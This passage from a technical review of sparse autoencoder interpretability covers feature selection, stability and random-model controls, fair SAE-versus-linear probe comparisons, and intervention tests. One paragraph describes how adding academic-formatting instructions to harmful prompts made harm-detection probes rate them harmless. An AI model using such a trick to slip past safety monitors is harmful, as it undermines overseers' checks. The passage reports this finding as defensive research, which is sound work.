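With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. At most 11 latents can have had values at or below −0.158, because with 12 the ratio would have been (1 + 12)/129 = 0.101, which exceeds q.

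### Were the other 383 latents noise?

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25 per cent of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that 75 per cent are noise or spurious correlations. But the method only limits false finds among the selected latents, not how many informative latents it misses, and judging by the reported numbers, it seems to have missed some. W was positive for 332 latents and negative or zero for 180. If W is positive as often as negative for uninformative latents, at most about 180 of the 332 are uninformative, so at least about 150 are informative. If a tenth of the 129 selected latents are false finds, the selection contains only about 116 informative latents.

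"Useless" also has a narrow meaning here. Two latents that activate on exactly the same sentences both count as useless, even if each predicts sentiment perfectly, because neither adds anything to the other. A latent that is unrelated to sentiment by itself counts as informative if it cancels another latent's noise.

Enkhbayar describes the latents with the most negative W, down to −0.445, as actively misleading. But useless latents are expected to have negative values about half the time, and the fourth step relies on this. A negative W means that a latent scored lower than its random copy once, which is not evidence that the latent is misleading.

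The guarantee depends on the quality of the copies. Enkhbayar drew them from a multivariate normal distribution, so the paper's statement that the method does not assume normality is wrong for this experiment. SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. Latent 26371, which had the third-highest W, is active on only 5 per cent of the sentences, but its normal copy is almost never exactly zero. Swapping the two would change the joint distribution, so the true false discovery rate could be higher or lower than 10 per cent. Even with perfect copies, the 10 per cent would be an average over many repetitions, not a limit for this list.

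Two other figures look stronger than they are. The reported accuracy of 77.4 per cent comes from the sentences on which Enkhbayar trained the classifier, and the paper is inconsistent about whether this classifier used only the selected latents or all the latents and their copies. Enkhbayar stresses that the average W of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, and treats a ratio of 2 to 3 as the usual threshold for a meaningful result. But selecting the top quarter of values from normally distributed noise would already give a ratio of 2.0.

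The 129 latents are still a more carefully chosen list than a ranking by mean difference would give. They are candidates for an association with the sentiment labels. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) points out that controlling selection errors in this way does not show whether changing a latent would affect the model's output.

### Repeating the selection

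Enkhbayar used a single random seed, and another set of random copies would probably have led to a somewhat different list. Similarly, any selection from a limited number of texts would probably change somewhat with different texts. In the earlier example with 100 texts and 16,384 latents, a latent with a true difference of 0.5 made the top 16 in only about 20 per cent of datasets. A latent with a true difference of 1 would do so in about 95 per cent, and an unrelated latent in about 0.1 per cent.

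One can estimate this stability by repeating the selection on random subsets of the training texts and counting how often each latent appears. This takes little compute because the stored activations can be reused. But overlapping subsets make the selection look more stable than it is, because a latent that differs between the classes by luck in the full set will tend to differ in its subsets too. Using two halves with no texts in common avoids this problem, although each half has less data. Two random lists of 16 latents would share 0.016 latents on average, so an overlap of two or three is far more than expected by chance.

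A low overlap may mean only that near-duplicate latents have replaced one another, which you can check by comparing the texts that activate them. A high overlap doesn't show that a latent has the right name, since the punctuation latent would appear in almost every subset. Leaving out one source of texts at a time is more likely to reveal the wrong name, if the sources differ in how their texts end.

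### Reading, editing and changing the texts

The simplest way to check a latent's name is to run the latent on a large and varied collection of texts and read examples from its whole range of activations, not only the highest. Researchers used this method to find that neuron 70M.L1.N111 responds to far more than "prime factors". A few pages of ordinary text would have been enough to check the name given to latent 105150.

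A more direct test would be to remove the final full stop from the ChatGPT texts, or add one to the human texts, and see whether the latent's activation depends on the punctuation or the author.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested latents that seem to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they ranked latents by how much more active they were on written-out reasoning than on general web text, relative to the standard deviation, and kept the top 100. Then they inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent into the web text. Depending on the combination, this made 45 to 90 per cent of the latents significantly more active, though some of these effects were small. In the three main models, 23 to 66 per cent of the latents showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard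 deviations).

For 248 of the remaining latents, a language model searched for counterexamples by writing texts that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and by paraphrasing reasoning texts so that the latent no longer activated. None of the 248 passed this test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to a formal academic tone. This second test is very strict, because a thorough search may find exceptions even for a latent that is right nearly all the time. The result would be easier to judge if the same search were run on latents with a well-established meaning. Ma and colleagues also note that the model being studied may represent reasoning across many latents.

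They suggest that SAE training itself favours such cues. Suppose that reasoning adds 1 along a fixed direction, for a word such as "wait", and a varied part spread over 100 other directions, with about 0.1 on each. Both parts have a length of about 1. If the decoder's directions are perpendicular, the penalty λ on activity reduces each latent's activation by λ/2 and sets any smaller activation to zero. With λ = 0.6, the latent for "wait" has an activation of 0.7, while nearly all of the others are at zero. Choosing latents by label will then find the latent for "wait" but miss the varied part of the reasoning.

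Testing a latent on texts from another setting can show that its name is too broad, as the French translations did for the "living room" latent. Such tests are also a better guide than the latents' descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents for that task by how relevant their descriptions were. The model ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, but this latent had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences, at 0.65. Keeping only the latent with the most relevant description raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.02 in this task and by 0.05 in another, but did not help in a third.

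An average over a dataset can hide that a latent matters for only part of the data. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a latent that seemed important for a task in which the model completes a sentence with one of two names, but it was involved only when the names came in one order. Researchers should therefore break scores down by source, length and any other property that varies within a class.

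### Comparing with an untrained model

A latent can have a clear meaning even if the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many cases, automatic descriptions predicted the latents' activations about as well for random models as for trained ones, although the gap was wider in small models.

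In random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, even in later layers. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A random network still turns each word into its own pattern of activations, so an SAE can find latents for words. Those latents are enough for any task that can be solved by recognising a few telltale words, which probably includes detecting French.

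One way to test whether a result depends on training is to repeat the whole analysis, including training the SAE and choosing the latents, on randomly initialised copies of the model. The p-value is calculated as in the shuffled-label test, with random models in place of shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value with 20 random models is 1/21 = 0.048. This tests whether the activations are more strongly related to the labels than those of an untrained network would be, whereas shuffling the labels tests only whether they are related at all.

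*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to ordinary probes on BERT, using 100 random models. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random models. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random models. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the word embeddings.

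Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so a less demanding control randomises the SAE instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept the decoder's directions close to random starting points. These SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction of length one can keep the required cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point and still have a component of 0.6 along something it has learned.

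### When the labels are wrong

When a latent's activations don't match the labels, the labels are sometimes wrong. CoLA is a standard collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found that latent 369585, from an SAE with about a million latents, seems to respond to ungrammatical text and predicts the CoLA labels with an AUC of 0.76. They read the sentences that activated it despite being labelled grammatical and found that many were ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco."

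They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took a majority vote. The vote differed from 25 per cent of the labels, compared with 13 per cent when CoLA's creators had native speakers check them. Some of the difference is probably due to the language models, whose majority vote rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but correct English.

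The latent, a probe on 128 latents and a logistic regression on the full activation vector were about equally accurate when scored against the vote. On the sentences where the vote and the original labels disagreed, the latent did best and the logistic regression worst. This comparison favours classifiers that fit the original labels poorly. Because there are only two possible answers, a classifier that reproduced every original label would get all of these sentences wrong, while random guessing would get about half right. Since the three were about equally accurate overall, the latent must have done worse than the others on the sentences where the vote and the labels agreed.

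The logistic regression also revealed the errors. "Susan hopes herself to sleep" and the same sentence about tobacco were among the sentences that it most confidently called ungrammatical, although they were labelled grammatical. Reading the examples on which a probe and the labels disagree most is therefore a useful check on any dataset, with or without an SAE.

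## Comparing sparse autoencoder probes with ordinary probes fairly

If sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents match concepts better than neurons do, a probe on a few latents might classify texts more accurately than an ordinary probe on the layer's full activation vector. Researchers have found SAE probes more accurate in some studies and less accurate in others, often after tuning one kind of probe more carefully than the other. When Kantamneni and colleagues tuned both kinds on 113 tasks, SAE probes gave no consistent improvement over ordinary ones.

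### How a comparison becomes unfair

Public collections offer several SAEs for the same layer, with different widths and values of L0, and each can supply probes with different numbers of latents. Suppose a researcher tries 30 SAE probes on a task and compares their best test score with that of one logistic regression on the activations. If all 31 probes are equally good and their scores differ only by independent luck, an SAE probe will come first on about 97 per cent of tasks. This bias towards SAE probes is smaller if they make similar mistakes.

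A comparison can also favour the ordinary probe, for example if the researcher tunes several kinds of ordinary classifier but tries only one SAE, with an L0 that is too low.

The ordinary probe also has an advantage that no experimental design can remove. An SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so they cannot contain information that the vector lacks, and they usually lose some. An SAE probe can therefore do better only by learning a better rule from the same examples, which is plausible when labels are scarce. If one latent detects French, the SAE probe has little left to learn, whereas a linear probe on the activations of Gemma-2-9B has to fit about 3,500 weights. Each latent's activation threshold also lets an SAE probe learn some nonlinear rules that a linear probe on the activations cannot.

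### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which this advantage would matter. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks include recognising front-page headlines, places in Manhattan and basketball players, and judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the layer 20 activations at the last token. The test sets averaged 1,945 examples.

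They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations and tried ten settings for each:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression on the leading principal components
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the labels of the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network with one to three hidden layers

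For the SAE probes they used only logistic regression, on 16 or 128 latents from SAEs of three different widths.

They called their test the "quiver of arrows". The arrows are the methods available to a researcher, who picks the one with the highest validation AUC for each task and reports its test AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues did this once with only the five ordinary methods and once with the SAE probes added. The change in test AUC measures what the SAE probes contribute. In this invented example, three methods are available:

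| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SAE probe | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Without the SAE probe, the researcher picks logistic regression and reports 0.91. When the SAE probe is added, the researcher picks it and reports 0.90, so it contributes −0.01. If the researcher picked by test score instead, the result would be 0.92 both times. Adding a method can never lower the best test score, so comparing the best test scores can't show that a new method does harm.

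In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. The researchers then tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they changed | How they compared the probes |
|---|---|---|
| scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | quiver of arrows |
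| class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | quiver of arrows |
| label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped | logistic regression against one SAE probe |
| changed texts | eight tasks with, for example, translated texts or cartoon characters instead of historical figures | logistic regression against one SAE probe |

They did not use the quiver in the last two conditions because the validation examples no longer resembled the test examples. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results on average at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise, although they did better on some individual datasets. On changed texts, they often did worse than logistic regression.

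When training sets were very small, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes. The experiment therefore shows that SAE probes were no better on average, but not whether a researcher could have told on which tasks SAE probes would do better.

Some of the other choices favoured the ordinary probes. The researchers used layer 20 because ordinary probes did best there, and they used only one kind of classifier for the SAE probes. For the changed texts, they used an SAE with an L0 of 114 because descriptions of its latents were available, although they had found that SAEs with a higher L0 make better probes. But they also chose the SAEs and the numbers of latents partly by test AUC, which favoured the SAE probes. When they compared the best SAE probe with the best ordinary one, without the quiver, the SAE probes still did worse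 on average.

They repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, except for the one with changed texts, and again found no improvement. This replication used a single SAE with an L0 of 55. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found that probes on a smaller Llama model worked best at an L0 of around 200, so with a less sparse SAE, the SAE probes might have come closer to the ordinary probes.

### Why the first results looked better

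The same researchers had earlier published a more favourable blog post, after a two-week project on about 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the best ordinary method in 27 per cent of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35 per cent of those with fewer than 34 training examples. They also won on more than 60 per cent of datasets when a large share of the training labels was wrong, but that experiment compared them only with logistic regression. The researchers concluded in the post that SAE probes were a useful addition to a researcher's methods. Kantamneni and colleagues had reversed that conclusion by the time they presented the full study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

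They had chosen the SAE for the first experiments by its test scores, but this does not explain the favourable results with scarce data. They picked one SAE for all datasets but picked the best ordinary method separately for each dataset, also by test score. Picking separately for each dataset benefits much more from lucky scores, so using the test data probably helped the ordinary probes more.

A more likely explanation is that they counted wins. SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses with small training sets. Suppose an SAE probe's AUC is on average 0.02 lower than the ordinary probe's, and the difference is normally distributed across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.05. The SAE probe will still win on Φ(−0.4) = 34 per cent of tasks. Those wins are useful only if the researcher can tell in advance where they will occur. On the noisiest datasets, Kantamneni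 and colleagues could not reliably pick the better method by validation score.

### Pooling over tokens

Anthropic had also reported some advantages for SAE probes in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), where Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. On synthetic prompts, SAE probes did about as well as ordinary probes trained on the activations, or slightly better. On a set labelled "human", the ordinary probes did slightly better. The SAE probe had its clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encoded as strings of letters and digits, where its AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary probe.

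Bricken and colleagues presented these results as preliminary and called probes on activations a strong baseline. They also trained some SAEs on extra biology text, which improved the SAE probes on every set except the "human" one. The ordinary probe had no comparable way to benefit from this text.

The results also depended on how the researchers combined the tokens of a prompt. SAE probes beat ordinary ones on the synthetic sets only with max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation on any token. Bricken and colleagues applied the same operation to each coordinate of the activation vector for the ordinary probe. This looks fair, but it suits latents much better than coordinates of the residual stream, which have little meaning of their own. Suppose that French lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and that each of two texts has two tokens:

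| | Text with a French word | Text without French |
|---|---|---|
| First token | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Second token | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Highest value of each coordinate | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Reading for French after pooling | 1 | 0.96 |
| Highest reading for French on any token | 1 | 0 |

Pooling the coordinates first makes the two texts look almost the same. A latent for French avoids this because the SAE measures the direction on each token before pooling, as in the last row.

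Kantamneni and colleagues therefore gave the ordinary probe a better way to combine tokens, called attention pooling:

score = Σ α_t (v·h_t), where α_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ exp(q·h_s)

Here h_t is the activation at token t, and both sums run over all tokens. Training sets the vector q, which determines how much each token counts, and the vector v, which determines what the probe extracts from it. If q·h is 4 for one token and 0 for two others, the first token has a weight of 0.96. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that this kind of pooling might improve both kinds of probe.

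| Ordinary probes available | SAE probes available | Tasks on which an SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| last token | max-pooled | 19.6% |
| last token or attention-pooled | last token or max-pooled | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent gain in the second row came from giving only the SAE probe access to the whole text. For example, attention pooling raised the ordinary probe's AUC from 0.78 to 0.87 for recognising places in Manhattan, and from 0.72 to 0.81 for hate speech.

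These percentages depend on very few tasks. The researchers describe a random sample of 60 datasets, but their detailed results list 46. The percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of those 46, and another sample could easily change the last two. The SAE probes also used at most 128 latents and had no attention pooling, so the experiment does not show how well they could do with equal tuning.

### Favourable results from the whole dictionary

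Kantamneni and colleagues used a small number of latents, whereas Gallifant and colleagues had their best results with the whole binarised dictionary. Their probes often beat both baselines at detecting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), harmful prompts and toxic text. The baselines were a probe on the hidden state at the last token and TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to words that occur in few texts.

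In another experiment, probes predicted whether the 9-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Gemma 2 would answer a question correctly. Probes on binarised latents generally did better than probes on hidden states. Latents from the 2-billion-parameter model predicted the larger model's success about as well as the larger model's own latents did.

The neural baseline used only one token, while the SAE probe combined information from all tokens. The results therefore show that the whole procedure works well, but not that the SAE is the reason. A probe that averaged the hidden states over the text, or used attention pooling, would have been a better test. TF-IDF covers the whole text, but it cannot use anything the model has computed.

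Kantamneni and colleagues also tried binarising latents and found that it made SAE probes worse. However, they binarised each latent's maximum activation across tokens, while Gallifant and colleagues binarised the sum. A latent with an activation of 0.3 on each of five tokens has a sum of 1.5, which becomes 1, but a maximum of 0.3, which becomes 0.

The two studies also used different tasks and numbers of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, concludes that their results need not contradict each other and warns against attributing the difference to pooling alone, since both studies tried pooling. Running both SAE methods and an attention-pooled baseline on the same tasks would help explain the difference.

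### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE probes generalise better to unfamiliar texts. They expected a probe on a few meaningful latents to ignore accidental patterns that a probe on the full activation vector might learn. The probes had to detect requests for harmful help in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Both sets included harmless instructions that quoted a harmful request, such as an instruction to count the words in the request.

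The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar set, and the best single latent did worse. Probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Choosing latents by mean difference and by L1 penalty gave similar results.

To make the comparison fairer, the team trained the SAEs further on chat data, because they suspected that the original SAEs had missed concepts specific to conversations. This improved the SAE probes but did not close the gap with ordinary probes. Probes on the SAE's reconstruction were slightly worse than probes on the original activations, so information lost in reconstruction explains part of the gap.

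The ordinary probe was already almost perfect, so an SAE probe could at best have matched it on this task. The ordinary probe also benefited from the SAEs. When the team looked at the latents that best separated the classes, they found one for question marks and realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed such differences before training either kind of probe, and they note that this put the SAE probes at a slight disadvantage.

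The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. They said the probing results alone would not have justified this, and also cited other negative results and known problems such as absorption. They still expected SAEs to help explore unexplained behaviour.

### Choosing latents by meaning

Sam Marks, who had worked on the experiment with biographies of nurses and professors, objected to this use of the evidence because even a perfect SAE, with one understandable latent for every concept, might not produce sparse probes that generalise better. Marks argued that sparse probing instead tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. In a fairer test of interpretability, a person would read the latents and decide which ones the probe may use.

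A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is useful in practice, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAE probes cannot. They also thought the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Both positions are reasonable. The experiments show that someone who has good labels and only needs a classifier should start with an ordinary probe, but they are weaker evidence about how well SAEs describe what a model represents.

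Few experiments have tried the test that Marks prefers. In the biographies task, people removed gender-related latents without gender labels, which would not have been possible with an ordinary probe trained only on profession. But deleting gendered words worked about as well, and Marks accepts that this weakens the evidence that the method will work on harder problems. Kantamneni and colleagues also got small gains at best when they chose latents by their descriptions.

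Bricken and colleagues interpreted SAE latents to find a weakness in their classifiers. One latent that counted as evidence of harmlessness responded to instructions about academic formatting. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE probe and the ordinary probe rated nearly all of them harmless. They also tried phrases that activated the most heavily weighted coordinates of the ordinary probe, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", but these had far less effect. A single coordinate is a poor guide to what a probe has learned, so a stronger comparison would have looked for the phrases that the whole ordinary probe rated most harmless. Kantamneni and colleagues used the whole probe in this way when they found that theirs relied on punctuation.

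SAEs may have a clearer advantage when no labels exist, because training an ordinary probe requires labels. A researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for can read the latents active on a set of texts and form hypotheses. A fair comparison would then be with other methods that need no labels, such as clustering the texts or asking a language model to describe them. Marks points out that semantic search through the training data was a good alternative to SAEs in an exercise where researchers looked for a model's hidden objective.

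### Newer comparisons

Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped for tests on models whose true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial data with known features. The best SAE design reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic regressions on the activations averaged 0.974. Wrong labels cannot explain this gap, because the true features are known. However, the logistic regressions were trained on labels for each feature, so the result shows that SAEs recover features imperfectly, but it doesn't show that a perfect SAE would make a poor probe.

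Korznikov and colleagues also concluded that a large dictionary can raise probing scores by itself. Researchers cannot detect this effect by comparing against an ordinary probe, so they also need a random baseline.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure that avoids many of the earlier problems. The researchers removed test texts that also appeared in training, and used mutual information to choose 1, 20 or 100 latents afresh in every fold. They used several random seeds for each SAE design. For comparison, they also trained probes on the full activation vector and on random active latents. They averaged every input over the same 64 tokens. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) also applies the same pooling to linear and SAE probes, and includes attention probes as a third type.

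At least one negative finding about SAEs has been directly challenged, but it concerns steering (adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output). Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that simple baselines steer models better than SAEs do, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) counters that SAEs can outperform them. This does not reverse the result for probes, because a latent that is good for steering is not necessarily good for classification.

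### What to equalise

Researchers who compare SAE probes with ordinary ones should equalise the following:

- Labelled data: Both probes need the same training, validation and test texts. Any choice of latents belongs inside the training folds.
- Search: Each side should have a similar number of layers, classifiers and settings to choose from, with every choice made by validation score. Ties should not always go to the same side.
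- Text: If one probe can use all the tokens, the other should too, with a pooling method that suits its inputs.
- Unlabelled data: If the SAE has had extra training on the topic, the comparison should include an SAE without it, or an ordinary method that can use the same text.
- Number of inputs: A claim about a small, readable set of 16 latents calls for a comparison with 16 neurons and 16 random latents, as well as with the full activation vector.
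- Human effort: Someone who reads latents to find spurious patterns should spend as long reading the texts that the ordinary probe scores highest.
- Scoring: Both probes should face the same familiar and unfamiliar test texts. The report should give the average difference and its uncertainty, not only the number of wins.

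## Testing whether the model uses what the probe found

A probe on carefully chosen latents can detect French almost perfectly in new texts even if no later layer uses those latents. To find out whether the model uses them, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes. In such experiments, the units that predict a concept best are often not the ones that affect the output most.

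### Changing the gender of Spanish words

Antverg and Belinkov, whose comparison of rankings and classifiers showed that a good classifier can hide a bad ranking, also tested whether multilingual BERT uses the top-ranked neurons. They changed the top k neurons on every word with the property in question, ran the remaining layers, and recorded which word the model produced. They did not mask the original word, so the model only had to reproduce it. They changed the neurons in two ways:

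- Ablation sets the neurons to zero.
- Translation pushes them towards the other class. For a masculine word, it adds α × (feminine average − masculine average) to each chosen neuron. The factor α is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest-ranked.

If the top neuron averages 0.5 on feminine words and 0.2 on masculine ones, translation raises its value by 8 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.4 on each masculine word.

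The researchers counted how often the model produced a wrong word, and how many of these errors were the right word in the wrong form. For example, if they had changed neurons for tense and the correct word was "makes", then "made" would count as the right word in the wrong form, but "prepared" would not.

For Spanish gender in layer 2, the researchers translated the 50 neurons with the largest differences between class averages (the probeless ranking). The model then got 49 per cent of the words wrong, and 37 per cent of all its predictions were the right word with the wrong gender. When they ablated the same 50 neurons, the model got only 1 per cent of the words wrong, and none of these errors were gender errors. In most cases, they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero without raising the error rate. When they zeroed 600 or 700, the model mostly produced punctuation.

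Someone who had only ablated these neurons might have concluded that the model doesn't use them. Other neurons probably carry the same information, and zeroing a neuron removes evidence for one gender without adding any for the other.

The ranking that worked best for probing did not work best for changing the output. With translation, the order of the rankings was almost the reverse of that in the probing tests, where the probeless ranking had usually come third. The table shows the share of predictions that were the right word with the wrong gender, and the number of neurons after which adding more stopped helping.

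| Spanish gender | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 2 | 29%, 50 neurons | 25%, 80 neurons | 37%, 50 neurons |
| layer 7 | 29%, 50 neurons | 31%, 50 neurons | 33%, 30 neurons |
| layer 12 | 26%, 130 neurons | 16%, 110 neurons | 35%, 60 neurons |

The results for English tense and Spanish number were closer. Across the nine combinations of property and layer, the probeless ranking had the highest share five times and the linear ranking four times. The probeless ranking never needed more neurons than the others, but it caused more errors unrelated to the property.

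Part of the probeless ranking's advantage may come from the translation formula, which moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between the class averages. The ranking picks the neurons with the largest differences, so it tends to make the largest change for a given number of neurons. A fairer test would compare changes of equal total size. Moving a neuron by eight times the difference between the classes may also take it well outside its normal range. The experiment therefore shows which neurons can change the gender of a word, but not how much the model relies on them in ordinary text.

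### Removing the groups that probes find useful

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared probing and ablation for groups of units in four image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class and layer, they sorted the units by how much more active each was on that class than on others. They divided the sorted units into four equal strips, then divided each strip into four by overall activity, giving 16 groups of equal size.

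They trained a linear probe on each group. They also set each group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. If "bookcase" fell from third place to tenth, the score was 7.

Probes did best on units that were much more active on the class than on other images, and also on units that were much less active on it. Removing the second kind did not affect how well the network recognised the class. Removing units that were both selective for the class and highly active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, removing this group lowered the rank of the bookcase class by almost 300 places. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, some other groups mattered too.

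Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes work partly because the units they favour overlap with those the network needs. However, ablation is biased towards active units, because lowering a unit's activation from 5 to 0 is a much larger change than lowering it from 0.1 to 0. A unit that is usually inactive for bookcases may still matter, because the network could use its inactivity as evidence for a bookcase. Testing this would require switching the unit on.

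### Estimating effects with gradients

Ablating every latent in a large dictionary separately would take thousands of runs of the model. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. It measures how fast the output changes as each activation changes, so

estimated effect = gradient × (new activation − old activation)

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how changing a latent would affect the model's output. For example, if a latent has an activation of 2 and the gradient of the log-probability of "bonjour" with respect to it is 0.3, setting the latent to zero should change the log-probability by about 0.3 × (0 − 2) = −0.6.

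The estimate can fail when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output is the smaller of a and 1, and a is 2. The gradient is 0, but setting a to zero would lower the output by 1. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the old and new activations. With ten points evenly spaced from 0 to 1.8, the gradient is 1 at the five points below 1 and 0 at the rest. The average is 0.5, so the estimated effect is 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1, which is correct.

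Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that the simple estimate was accurate for most SAE latents but too small in the earliest parts of the model, so they used integrated gradients. They used such estimates to choose latents in the experiment with biographies of nurses and professors, and to find the latents behind subject–verb agreement. In Pythia-70M, about 100 components explained most of the performance on agreement, while explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding numbers were about 500 components and 50,000 neurons.

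This comparison favours latents because the components also include the SAEs' reconstruction errors, each of which is a whole vector. The gap disappeared in Arora and colleagues' later comparison with MLP neurons.

Attribution needs no class labels, but the researcher has to choose an output to measure, such as the difference between the log-probabilities of "is" and "are".

### Why observation cannot settle the question

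Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues used FDFI, an importance test that allows for correlations between latents, to choose 39 latents that help predict the model's log-probability for the right answer on prompts about languages. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero raised the probability of "Turkish" only to 0.353. Setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much.

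They chose this example after seeing the overall results, to illustrate the problem. But they also prove that observed activations and outputs do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. A case with two units shows why.

Suppose both units always have the same activation X, so that H = (X, X), and the output is F = x₂, the second unit's activation. A probe on the first unit predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1. The probe therefore predicts that raising only the first unit's activation by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the output doesn't change.

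Now consider other models, with the output

F = x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂)

where t is any number. Since x₁ = x₂ on every text, these models all produce the same activations and outputs as the original. But raising the first unit by 1 now changes the output by t, which could be large, zero or negative. No correlation, difference in averages or probe weight can tell these models apart, however many texts the researcher collects.

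The general proof uses the same idea. Activations vary from text to text only in certain directions. If the average change made by an intervention lies even partly outside these directions, the data are compatible with any effect, unless the researcher knows more about how the model computes its output.

In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so their activations differed in at most ten directions out of thousands. Over 99.9 per cent of the length of a typical steering vector lay outside these directions. With many more texts, the activations might vary at least slightly in every direction, and the proof would no longer apply. An ordinary linear probe could still predict the wrong effect, however. A researcher who has the model's weights can avoid the problem by computing the gradient.

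### Three sources of error

Guo and colleagues also worked out exactly how a linear probe's prediction differs from the gradient's. Let Δ be the change that an intervention makes to the activation vector on a given text, and g the gradient of the output on that text. The attribution α is the average of Δ·g over texts. The probe's prediction is ρ. Four more quantities are needed:

- ū is the average change, and γ is the average gradient.
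- b is the slope of the best linear fit of the output to the whole activation vector.
- v is how far the whole vector typically moves, from text to text, when the probe's input changes by as much as the intervention changes it.

Then ρ = v·b and α = ū·γ + e, where e is the average of (Δ − ū)·(g − γ). Adding and subtracting v·γ gives

ρ − α = v·(b − γ) + (v − ū)·γ − e

The term v·(b − γ), called the Stein residual, compares the slope across texts with the model's average sensitivity on those texts. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations.

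The omitted-variable term, (v − ū)·γ, arises when other units vary with the probe's input but the intervention leaves them unchanged. It is the whole error in the example with two equal units. Split or absorbed latents could cause the same problem, because their activations depend on one another.

The last term, e, is the edit–gradient covariance. It matters when the intervention makes larger changes on texts where the model is more sensitive. Steering makes the same change on every text, so e is zero. Ablation changes a latent more on texts where it is more active, so e can be large.

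Guo and colleagues illustrate each term with a small example. The actual effects in the table follow from the formulas for the output.

| Activation | Output | Intervention | Probe's prediction ρ | Attribution α | Actual average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| two equal units | x₂ | add 1 to the first unit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | set to zero | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

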